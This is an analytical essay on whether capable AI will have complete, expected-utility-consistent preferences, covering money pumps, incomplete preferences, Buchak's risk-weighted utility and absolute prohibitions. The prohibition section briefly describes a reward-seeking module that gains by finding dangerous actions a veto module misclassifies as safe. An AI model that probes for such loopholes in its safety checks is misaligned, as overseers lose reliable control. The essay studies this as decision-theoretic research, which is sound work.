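Gustafsson's money pumps rely on the assumption that only the options still available should guide each choice. An agent following Thornley's rule violates this by considering an offer that is no longer available. Whether or not that is rational, a forecast about AI depends on what a capable agent would do. The rule requires some memory of past offers, but it protects the agent from every money pump for completeness without making it give up anything it values. A capable agent with gaps in its preferences therefore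 seems to have little reason to refuse the rule.

### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI cite and found that none proves that every agent whose choices don't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Those writers have often claimed that the theorems settle the matter.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
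| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit the expected utility formula | They don't mention losses or dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if it revises them by a non-standard rule | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences open |
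| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It concerns only beliefs, and doesn't mention losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents lose something by leaving options unranked, since it does connect dominated strategies with expected utility. But it applies only to agents that can already rank all their options, so it can't show this.

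In 2007, Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley also argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness and therefore confused having no cycles with being transitive. The agent with the egg and the album, for example, has no cycle of strict preferences, but we still can't put its options in a single order.

Thornley's title annoyed many readers. Some replied that the theorems exist and are plainly about coherence. They preferred a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent that avoids harming itself in some way must be consistent in some way. One commenter gave this example. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for every swap between two situations, where a negative price means that someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose also that no series of swaps returns it to where it started with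 less money. Then if it would pay to move from situation A to B, and from B to C, someone would have to pay it to move from C back to A.

This is a theorem about avoiding losses, but it starts from an agent with a price for every swap, which already assumes completeness, and it rules out only cycles. The commenter pointed out the assumption himself, and he and Thornley ended up agreeing about the mathematics. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow dominated strategies. Whatever the results are called, none of the theorems on the list settles the separate question of whether advanced AI will have complete preferences.

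Other critics objected that nobody had made the strong claim that Thornley attacks. Several of the writers he quotes say only that an incoherent agent would do worse in some situations, which may never arise. One critic noted that it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except in one trivial matter that never comes up. AI Impacts claims only that there is a pressure towards coherence, which for all we know may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant". Omohundro, however, did present the stronger claim as a theorem.

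More importantly, the objection doesn't help the coherence argument. Thornley replies that he is attacking the weak claim too. If an agent with gaps follows his rule, the gaps never lead it to a dominated strategy it could have foreseen, however unlikely the situation. Since the gaps can't cause such a loss, there isn't even weak pressure to remove them. I think Thornley's reply is the clearest win in the exchange.

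*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a 2023 forum post written in response, stated the disputed claim as a precise conjecture about games and gave a counterexample. A player can either pass and get 0 or name a whole number, losing 1 if it matches a hidden number and winning 1 if it doesn't. Passing is not a dominated strategy, because any number the player names could be the hidden one. Yet no expected-utility maximizer would pass. There are infinitely many numbers, so even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, some numbers must have less than a one-in-a-million-and-one chance of being the hidden one, and naming one of those is worth more than passing.

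The player here can rank all three outcomes, so the example doesn't depend on gaps, but it does depend on an infinite set of possibilities. A commenter objected that someone who refuses such good odds is still passing up free money. That seems a fair criticism of the player, but it also implies that avoiding dominated strategies is too weak a standard to produce expected-utility maximization in every game. According to the post, the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for games in which only one move matters. That presumably requires a finite number of options, since a player who could name any number in a single move would face the same counterexample.

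### Whether the rule fills in the missing preferences

Thornley's rule makes the agent keep the album once it has turned down the egg with the dollar, so the agent then looks like one that prefers the album to the bare egg. Several commenters concluded that the rule prevents losses only by making the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Bales defines preferences by how an agent would choose, because he wants to predict behaviour. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for this purpose, though he doesn't develop the argument.

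A utility function can fit what the agent does in one series of trades. We could give the album and the egg with a dollar the same utility, and the bare egg a lower one. But this function would wrongly predict that a copy of the agent offered only the album or the bare egg always takes the album, when it will sometimes take the bare egg. We could repair the function by treating "the album, after turning down the egg with a dollar" as a separate outcome. But this kind of redescription can make any behaviour look coherent, and we would need to know the agent's history before we could predict anything.

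*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives the formal version of this defence. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, by picking carelessly among options it doesn't rank. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on one of Bradley's. The agent first discards every plan worse than some other available plan. It then discards any plan exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this step as needed. If several plans remain, it may choose any that was not strictly worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point.

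In the egg example, the agent begins with three plans: keep A, trade for B and stop, or trade for B and then for A−. It discards the third plan because keeping A is better. It may choose either of the others. If it trades for B, it then faces a choice between B and A−, which it doesn't rank. But it could have kept A, which is better than A−, so the rule excludes A−.

Petersen proves that agents using the rule are invulnerable whether they choose their favourite plan afresh at every step or predict their own later choices and plan around them. Agents that make a resolute choice, picking a plan at the start and keeping to it, are also invulnerable, almost by definition. The results extend to uncertain events, but if an agent chooses afresh at every step, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The results for agents that predict their own choices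 don't need this condition. The preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as they contain no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference.

The trammelling concern, as he calls it, is that repeated choices will gradually complete the agent's preferences. Where the agent knows what choices it could face, he answers the concern by distinguishing what the agent is permitted to choose from what it happens to choose. Imagine a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. This doesn't show that it preferred hay all along, and tomorrow it might walk to the water.

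The answer changes when the agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose it trades the egg and a dollar for the album, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers it the egg alone. To avoid regret it must keep the album, so its earlier choice has narrowed what it may do now. Petersen proves that this narrowing happens only when new options appear, and that even then the agent can choose freely among options it doesn't rank against each other, provided none of them is worse than something else. If its options fall into groups, with all options comparable within a group and none comparable between groups, the best option in each group always remains open.

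This last result assumes that comparability is transitive, which excludes many everyday gaps. A dollar may not settle the choice between the egg and the album, but a million dollars probably would. The egg is then comparable with the egg plus a million dollars, which is comparable with the album, but the egg and the album aren't comparable with each other, so the options no longer fall into separate groups. Petersen's result about options that nothing beats doesn't need this assumption, so gaps can still persist here, but he gives no similar count of how many will. He also leaves out cases that combine chance events with options the agent had never considered.

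John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Petersen had moved the problem to the beginning, when the agent chooses a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Someone who cares about what the machine does won't be much reassured that it could have chosen a different plan. Petersen answered that choosing B when offered A, an improved A and B doesn't show that the agent prefers B, because it might choose the improved A if offered the same three options again.

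Each of them is right about a different case. If we switch on a machine once and it immediately settles on a plan for every contingency, Wentworth's description will fit everything it does afterwards. If we run many copies, or the same machine faces the same choice repeatedly, the gaps will make its choices vary in ways that no single utility function predicts. The exchange matters particularly for proposals to use gaps to keep AI willing to be shut down, which work only if the gaps affect behaviour.

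### Whether an agent would gain by closing its gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that even an agent that can protect itself from losses would do better with complete preferences. Wentworth had defended incomplete preferences four years earlier, but a colleague's argument about contracts changed his mind.

Their example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza and rank the toppings differently.

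| Person | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
| John | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |

Suppose John and David share a pizza, strangers offer to swap it for another, and either John or David can veto a trade. The pair behaves like a single agent with two utility functions, which prefers one pizza to another only when both functions rank it higher. The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair can get stuck with mushroom when two trades would have brought them pepperoni, which both of them like better.

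Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on trades from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on trades from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then have complete preferences, with sausage ranked first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If offers of pepperoni for anchovy are twice as common as offers of anchovy for mushroom, this contract would be unfair to David, who would keep losing his anchovies. They can fix this by having John give up his veto for certain and David give up his with a probability of one half. On average the pair then makes both trades equally often, so it has anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often.

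Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent that prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either. Adding a preference for C over A makes C more frequent, and adding one for B over C makes C less frequent. If the agent adds each preference with the right probability, these effects cancel, and the only overall change is that it gets B more often and A less often. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences until some utility function fits its choices.

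They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. It requires John and David to agree on how likely the various offers are, and their contract might need to change when they learn something new. Commenters added that contracts cost money to arrange and that some trades can't be reversed. If a trade kills John, no later trade will compensate him. The oddest feature of the example, acknowledged in the post, is that John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future whenever someone offers them a pizza.

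Thornley replies with the Caprice Rule: an agent should not follow a series of trades if another available series does at least as well by every utility function and better by at least one. Suppose the agent has mushroom and knows that someone will offer it anchovy, then pepperoni in exchange for the anchovy. Both utility functions rank pepperoni above mushroom, so an agent using the rule won't keep the mushroom. It will take the anchovy, and may then keep it or trade it for pepperoni. The agent gets the benefit of the contract without signing one, and its preferences remain incomplete.

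The remaining case is an agent that can't foresee later trades. It may well keep the mushroom and miss the pepperoni, but since it doesn't know that pepperoni was available, it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents are usually somewhere in between, thinking about the future without knowing exactly which trades they will be able to make, and that this problem is easy to miss in small decision trees. Thornley extended the rule to cover it. If there is a 50% chance that someone will offer pepperoni for anchovy, the agent can treat taking the anchovy as a gamble between the two toppings, with odds that also depend on how likely it is to accept the offer. It then compares this gamble with mushroom and takes whichever it prefers. If it prefers neither, neither choice is dominated.

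Thornley's argument seems the better one, as long as the agent makes its own plans. The case for completing preferences is stronger when something with foresight designs an agent that lacks it, as a training process might. A designer who knew that chances to reach pepperoni through anchovy were common could improve the agent's results by making it accept anchovy every time. Thornley accepts this, but shows that the benefit depends on which opportunities the designer expects. Suppose a shortsighted agent will choose once between the egg and the album. In half of cases, choosing the album would lead to an offer of the egg with a dollar, and in the other half, choosing the egg would lead to an offer of the album with a dollar. Whatever the designer makes it choose, it has a 50% chance of ending up with something it could have improved on. If the first situation instead has a 60% chance, making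 the agent always choose the album reduces that risk to 40%, but only foresight can remove it.

Thornley also concedes a weakness in his position. An agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't need to close them, but it has no reason to avoid closing them, because replacing a gap with a preference won't lead it to do anything that it now disprefers. If training, or its own later decisions, added preferences one at a time, it would have no reason to reverse the change. A related objection, posted later on a forum, is that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps and a special rule for handling them can probably build an equally capable one with complete preferences and no such rule, and that the second design may be simpler. If so, there is some reason to expect complete preferences when developers don't care either way, but it doesn't follow that an agent with gaps would be less capable.

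### Whether AI will avoid exploitation at all

Bales rejects the premises that every violation of the axioms allows a guaranteed loss and that advanced AI will avoid such losses. His reasons do not depend on Thornley's claim about gaps.

The first premise fails at continuity, the axiom without a money pump. Bales considers whether a stranger could exploit an AI that values some outcome infinitely by promising it infinite value for £100. The AI might well refuse, because it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more for the same goal elsewhere. He suggests that researchers could keep continuity as an explicit simplifying assumption instead of dropping it. They could also use formal models that do without completeness as well, though his third premise concerns how much a model helps us predict.

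On the second premise, he concludes that complete immunity to exploitation is probably not worth achieving. Besides company boards, he points to democracies, which compete with other states for money and military power. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Countries keep holding elections anyway, either because such cycles do little harm or because the benefits of elections outweigh it. He admits that this is loose evidence about a single artificial mind. But cycles can cost an agent money at every step. If successful institutions can tolerate them, a capable AI could presumably tolerate gaps in its preferences that do it no harm.

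## Risk attitudes and absolute prohibitions outside expected utility

An agent can rank every option, with no gaps and no cycles, and still not maximize expected utility. It might care about how a gamble's prizes are spread out as well as their average value, which breaks independence. Or it might refuse to risk some outcome no matter how small the chance, which breaks continuity. Thornley's defence of preferential gaps doesn't apply to such an agent, because its preferences have no gaps.

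### The Allais choices

Allais's 1953 example has two choices. The first is between $1M for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1M and a 10% chance of $5M. Many people take the certain $1M in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5M in the second.

A raffle with 100 tickets shows what is odd about this pair of answers.

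| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10% chance | $0 | $5M | $0 |

The safe million and the mixed gamble pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do the 11% chance and the 10% chance. Independence requires the agent to ignore those tickets. Tickets 1 to 11 offer the same choice both times, so an agent that takes the safe million should also take the 11% chance.

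The algebra confirms this. If an expected-utility maximizer prefers the safe million to the mixed gamble, then

u($1M) > 0.89u($1M) + 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0), so 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).

If it prefers the 10% chance to the 11% chance, then

0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0), so 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M).

These two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so we can't explain the common answers by saying that extra money matters less to a millionaire.

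A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: rejecting expected utility theory, calling the common answers irrational, or redescribing the outcomes until the answers fit. For example, winning nothing may feel much worse to someone who turned down a certain million. Suppose $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. Without disappointment, the mixed gamble has an expected utility of 1.04, so the safe million is better only if the disappointing $0 has a utility below −4. The regret would have to be more than four times as bad as a million dollars is good. Some people may feel that way, but we would need evidence before assuming it about a machine.

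### Buchak's alternative

Buchak rejects expected utility theory. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains, her theory adds a third component to utilities and probabilities, which is how much weight the agent gives to benefits that it will get only some of the time. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The agent is sure to get at least u(x₁). It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

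REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a benefit with a 50% chance gets a quarter of its full weight instead of half, so the agent is cautious.

Now apply r(p) = p² to the Allais choices, with the same utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5:

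- The safe million is worth 1.
- The mixed gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985.
- The 11% chance is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- The 10% chance is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.0150.

The agent takes the certain $1M in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second, as many people do. For this agent, reducing a 100% chance of at least $1M to 99% lowers an option's value by about 0.02, while reducing an 11% chance of winning to 10% lowers it by much less.

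This caution differs from valuing extra money less. Buchak describes someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with an expected utility of 4.01. With r(p) = p² the start-up is worth 3.10, and with r(p) = √p it is worth 4.88, even though the utilities and probabilities are the same.

Buchak also proves a representation theorem, on which an agent's preferences determine its probabilities, its risk function and its utilities (apart from the choice of zero and unit) if those preferences satisfy a weaker set of axioms than expected utility theory needs. An observer could therefore in principle work out all three from the agent's choices, so breaking independence in this way doesn't make an agent erratic.

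Buchak's theory doesn't cover every violation of independence. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. They seem to prefer known odds, and no single set of probabilities fits both preferences.

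### Making the choices in sequence

Critics argue that an agent with Allais preferences will pay for things it could have for free. Suppose the raffle has two stages. The organizers first check whether the agent's ticket is between 12 and 100. If so, the agent gets $1M. If not, it may take $1M or swap it for a 10/11 chance of $5M. Before the check, planning to refuse the swap guarantees $1M, worth 1, and planning to accept it gives the mixed gamble, worth 0.985, so the cautious agent wants to refuse. But once it knows its ticket is between 1 and 11, the swap is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, so it will accept.

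Before the draw, a trader offers to cancel the swap and guarantee the agent $990,000. If the agent's utility is proportional to money up to $1M, this is worth 0.99. The agent foresees that it would otherwise accept the swap, compares 0.99 with 0.985, and takes the guarantee. It ends up with $10,000 less than the $1M it could have had by refusing both offers.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* includes another case in which any agent with the common Allais preferences loses money, whatever it would do about the swap. The agent gets the 11% chance if a fair coin lands heads and the mixed gamble if it lands tails. After the flip, a trader will offer to exchange the 11% chance for the 10% chance, or the mixed gamble for the safe million, for $2. The agent will accept either offer. But before the flip, its overall odds are the same with or without the exchanges: a 50% chance of $1M, a 5% chance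 of $5M and a 45% chance of nothing. An agent that looks ahead will therefore pay the trader $1 before the flip not to make the offers, since otherwise it will pay $2 for no improvement in its odds.

The harm may be limited in practice. Stuart Armstrong, in *Money pumping* (2009), distinguishes money pumps that return an agent to its original situation from weaker ones that take its money only once per set-up. Here the trader needs a new raffle each time and must control what the agent can choose after the draw.

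### Keeping to the plan

An agent can avoid these losses by sticking to the plan that looked best at the start. It plans to refuse the swap and does so even when its ticket turns out to be between 1 and 11, so it has no reason to pay for the guarantee. In the coin case, it plans to make no exchanges, because they wouldn't improve its overall odds.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on a 1988 result by Peter Hammond: if an agent always follows through on its plans, and its choices depend only on what is still possible, it must satisfy independence. An agent that violates independence can therefore still follow through on its plans if its choices also depend on what is no longer possible. Edward McClennen developed this approach, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina,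 1989) reaches a similar position by arguing that a risk can still matter to an agent after it has passed. On this view, an agent that has just faced an 89% chance of $1M isn't in the same position as one that is offered the swap without having faced that chance.

*Money-Pump Arguments* raises a dilemma for resolute choice. If the agent still prefers the swap when it is offered, refusing means acting against its own preference. If making the plan changed its preferences, it avoided the loss only by giving up the preferences it was supposed to defend. A defender could answer that the agent cares about keeping to its plan, but Gustafsson sees no reason to care about a past plan for its own sake. He also mentions evidence that people do not let traders pump them repeatedly, and suggests that people who change their preferences to avoid this have learned the argument's lesson.

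This may be a good objection to calling resolute choice rational, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict a machine's behaviour. The resolute agent refuses the swap after the draw but accepts the same swap when it is offered alone. A utility function over amounts of money can't describe both choices, even if the agent changed its preferences in between. The agent still violates independence, but it no longer loses money to the trader.

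Another argument for independence, made by Benja Fallenstein in 2012 and discussed in the LessWrong essay, doesn't involve a trader. It holds that if one result of an experiment would make a course of action more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. The cautious agent breaks this rule. It likes the swap more after learning that its ticket is between 1 and 11, and the swap makes no difference if the ticket is between 12 and 100, yet beforehand it plans to refuse. The essay replies that an agent may judge a whole plan at once instead of adding up its branches. This alternative is coherent, but the reply gives no reason to expect an AI to adopt it.

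### What training would reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a numerical reward, often scores a whole sequence of actions rather than each step. This alone is unlikely to produce resolute agents, because ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase its *average* reward. Suppose the rewards for $0, $1M and $5M are 0, 1 and 1.5. Before the draw, planning to accept the swap averages 1.04 and planning to refuse averages 1. After the draw, accepting averages 1.36 and refusing still gets 1. The system should learn to accept in both situations, as independence requires.

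Training would have to penalize risk to produce the Allais pattern. Suppose developers ran each plan many times and scored the distribution of results with r(p) = p². The plan to refuse would score 1 and the plan to accept 0.985, so training would favour a system that refuses after the draw. If the system also trained on the swap alone, where accepting scores 1.24, it would learn to accept there. It would then be resolute, as long as it could tell the two situations apart.

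This argument concerns what the scores reward and doesn't show what systems learn. One could test it by training a system on the two-stage raffle and on the swap alone, then checking whether it treats the same offer differently. Systems don't always learn exactly what their training rewards, so the system might treat the offer the same way in both cases even if the reasoning about the scores is correct.

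A separate result suggests that the cautious agent would often act like an expected-utility maximizer anyway. Armstrong argued in 2009 that an agent that doesn't love risk should follow expected utility if it expects to face many independent gambles with limited spread and results that add up. Suppose our agent could take the mixed gamble 10,000 times and its utilities added together. It would almost certainly end up with 10,300 to 10,500 units, compared with 10,000 from taking the safe million every time. Even with r(p) = p², it should take the gambles. An AI that makes thousands of small decisions might therefore show its caution only when one decision is large enough to dominate the rest.

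*On The Independence Axiom* objects to the axiom because many gambles multiply wealth instead of adding to it. For example, a bet that doubles your wealth on heads and takes 60% of it on tails gains 20% on average, but one head and one tail leave you with only 80% of what you had. Average gains can therefore mislead. An agent that wants long-run growth should refuse to stake everything on this bet over and over, but it can follow this policy without breaking the axiom by maximizing the expected logarithm of its wealth, which is a form of expected utility.

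### Outcomes that no gain can outweigh

Violations of continuity are harder to exploit than violations of independence. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity. The agent compares two lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next-worst only if those chances are equal. No trader can lead this agent into a sure loss.

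Gustafsson offers something close to a money pump. If an agent values some outcome infinitely more than what it has, a trader can charge it a fixed fee for as small a chance of that outcome as the trader likes. The agent should also be willing to pay *any* finite fee for that chance, which seems fanatical. He concedes that infinite differences in value, if they are rational, may justify such payments.

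One obvious way for an AI to break continuity is to follow an absolute prohibition, such as never killing anyone, whatever the benefit. If the rule forbids only actions that are certain to kill, it allows a 99% risk. If it forbids any risk, the AI can't drive to a supermarket. Staying at home carries some risk too, so the AI would have to choose whichever action was least likely to kill someone, even if the difference were one in a trillion. Its other values would matter only when two actions carried exactly the same risk.

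*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) tries to solve this by rounding. Each action gets a duty score, which measures how far it is expected to break the system's duties, and an expected value, which covers everything the system values. The system rounds the duty score to the nearest multiple of some number n, picks the action with the best rounded score, and uses the unrounded expected value to break ties. Suppose that killing one person for certain scores −1 and n is 0.04. A 1% risk of killing someone then scores −0.01, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. But no benefit can justify a certain killing if another option rounds to zero.

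Rounding the score works better than ignoring small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people scores −1,000, so the system still gives it great weight. Rounding also allows sensible choices when every option is bad. If the system must choose between a 60% and a 60.1% risk of killing someone, both scores round to −0.60, so it may take the slightly greater risk to cure a billion headaches.

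The rounded rule still breaks continuity. If the benefit is large enough, the system clearly prefers a 1.9% risk of killing someone to doing nothing, but it rejects a 2.1% risk however large the benefit. Continuity requires a probability at which the system is indifferent, and there is none. Barrington uses a case about a man called Ronnie to show that the rule also breaks independence.

Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many deaths. If an empty chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do nothing. The 1% risk of killing Amber rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger to prevent the possible deaths. But he should pull it only because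 he doesn't know whether the chamber in position is loaded. If he knew that it was, he would be forbidden to pull the trigger, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to.

Barrington replies that this isn't irrational for someone who cares about duties as well as outcomes. Money pumps show that an agent ends up with a worse outcome, and an absolutist accepts worse outcomes when the alternative is to break a duty. But Ronnie's case raises a further problem. If someone offered to tell him which chamber was in position, he would want to refuse, because knowing would stop him from pulling and many people might die. He would even pay to stay ignorant. Resolute choice could prevent this, but he would have to plan to pull no matter what he learned. He might then kill Amber knowing for certain that he was doing so, which the prohibition was meant to prevent.

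### Whether a prohibition would survive training

One of the two ways Barrington suggests developers could train such a system is to reward it according to the risks it takes as well as the results. For example, a painkiller might cure a headache but have a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary learner gets a reward when the drug works and a large penalty when the patient dies. An absolutist system would get a penalty for prescribing the drug even when it works.

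The other approach uses one module to look for the most rewarding action and another to veto any action with too high a risk of breaking a duty. Barrington notes that Hendrycks and colleagues used a similar design successfully in limited settings in 2021. Their result is some evidence that such a system can be built, but not that the prohibition would still work in a much more capable one.

Barrington claims that neither system would face pressure to become a value maximizer. The first gets a penalty for taking forbidden risks, so it gets the most reward by obeying the prohibition. In the second, the reward-seeking module learns that proposing a forbidden action gains it nothing, because the other module will veto it.

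This shows that training need not push a system towards maximizing the value of outcomes alone. But the first system may still be maximizing expected reward. Its choices could be coherent if the description of each outcome includes the risks it took, even though they aren't coherent when outcomes are described only in terms of deaths and headaches. The argument also covers only the pressure from the reward. A developer whose product keeps losing business to less scrupulous rivals might change the reward, and a system that can modify itself might reconsider the prohibition. Barrington accepts that a system will have an incentive to look for loopholes in its duties. The reward-seeking module would benefit from finding dangerous actions that the other module misclassifies as safe.

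Small risks are a harder problem, because they add up. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Each risk rounds to zero, but on average the system kills one person a day. Barrington recognizes that someone could split a forbidden act into a series of permitted risks, and suggests rounding more finely as the system takes more risk. This would keep the deaths from adding up, but the system might eventually be unable to do anything useful, as with the rule that forbids any risk. It would also have to remember all the risks it had taken. A thousand copies that each kept a separate count could together take a thousand times the intended risk.

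A large but finite penalty might achieve most of what an absolute prohibition does. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that utility functions can express the preferences that rules define and can settle conflicts between rules. Suppose killing someone has a utility of −1,000,000 and no benefit the system could achieve is worth more than 1,000. The system would never knowingly kill for a benefit, but it could accept a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone for any benefit worth more than 0.001. It would count a million one-in-a-million risks as equivalent to one death, without needing a threshold or a special memory. It would satisfy all four axioms, so a machine can refuse to kill for any gain within its reach and still maximize expected utility. However, the safeguard depends on the limit of 1,000, and a system that discovered a benefit worth more than 1,000,000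 could decide to kill for it.

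## How much consistency a mind needs and how much it can afford

A machine with an absolute prohibition, or with Buchak's attitude to risk, breaks the axioms by following a different rule. A machine may also break them because it can't do all the reasoning they require. Philosophers have argued about how inconsistent something can be before it stops having beliefs and preferences. Computer scientists and economists have studied how much consistency a physical machine can achieve.

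### The least rationality a mind can have

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a stranger whose language we don't speak. Suppose she looks out at the rain and says something. We can guess it means "it's raining" only if we assume she believes what is plainly true. If her beliefs might be mostly false, or might contradict one another, her words could mean anything. Davidson concluded that if we can't interpret a creature's behaviour as showing a largely consistent set of beliefs, we have no reason to think it has beliefs.

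He held a similar view of preferences, which he compared to lengths. We can assign lengths to sticks only because "longer than" is transitive. If A were longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, no set of lengths would fit. Similarly, if most of a creature's preferences formed cycles, we would have no grounds for saying that it preferred anything. If cycles were only occasional, the rest of its behaviour would still show what it wanted.

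Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion by thinking about prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer can't trace its circuits, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move. In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour this way.

If Davidson and Dennett are right, no artificial mind could be wholly non-rational. A machine whose behaviour showed no rational pattern would, like the pocket calculator, have no preferences, and so could not have inconsistent ones.

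Stephen Stich, another philosopher, thought this set the standard too high. He pointed to experiments in which ordinary people make systematic mistakes in logic and probability, yet nobody doubts that these people have beliefs. He and Dennett disagreed about a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. Stich thought we could simply say that the boy made a mistake and believes he gave the right change. Dennett replied that there may be no exact answer to what the boy believes at that moment. Stich later argued that we credit a creature with beliefs when its thinking resembles ours, mistakes included, rather than when it meets a standard of rationality.

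In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak set a lower standard. An agent must make some, but not all, of the inferences that its beliefs support. It must sometimes remove inconsistencies and sometimes act as its beliefs and desires make appropriate. We shouldn't ask for more, because human memory is limited. Cherniak (1983) objected that philosophers had almost universally assumed that agents have an idealized memory, whereas people can think about only a few of their beliefs at once. A man may know that flames ignite petrol and that he is holding a lit match, yet use the match to look into a petrol tank because he doesn't connect the two beliefs.

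Cherniak's standard excludes a mind that never draws an appropriate inference, but it allows one that fails to do so most of the time, and it doesn't require a mind to satisfy the four axioms. If Stich is right, a capable machine could reason so differently from us that words like "belief" and "desire" hardly fit it. That would limit how we could describe the machine without limiting what it could do. Even Davidson's standard allows plenty of departures from the axioms, since someone who makes the common Allais choices is easy to understand.

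### Why no mind can be fully consistent

A truth table can show whether a set of beliefs is consistent by listing every combination of true and false in its own row. Three beliefs need 8 rows, and each further belief doubles the number. Cherniak imagined a machine that checks a row in the time light takes to cross a proton. A person has far more than 138 beliefs, but a table for just 138 logically independent beliefs would have 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, and the machine could not finish it in 20 billion years.

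A truth table is a crude method, and modern programs often solve much larger problems by exploiting their structure. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. No such method can exist if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check.

Choosing well presents the same difficulty. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, artificial intelligence researchers have shown that maximizing expected utility and following the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence are both computationally intractable.

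Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, worked out which expected-utility preferences an agent could follow without having to solve such problems. His agent makes many decisions at once, like an investor choosing among hundreds of assets. He calls its choices tractable if the computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the description of its options. This test is generous, since time that grows with the square of the length, or even its hundredth power, would pass, but time that doubles with every extra decision fails.

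Suppose the agent faces 100 yes-or-no decisions, and no choice restricts another. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The problem becomes easy if the agent's utility function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent can make each decision separately and has to evaluate only 200 options.

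Camara proved that, assuming P ≠ NP, these are the only expected-utility preferences that remain tractable when the items are interchangeable, as dollars from different assets are. For an investor who cares about total income to have tractable preferences, she would have to be neutral about risk, because a cautious investor can't judge one asset without knowing what the others will pay.

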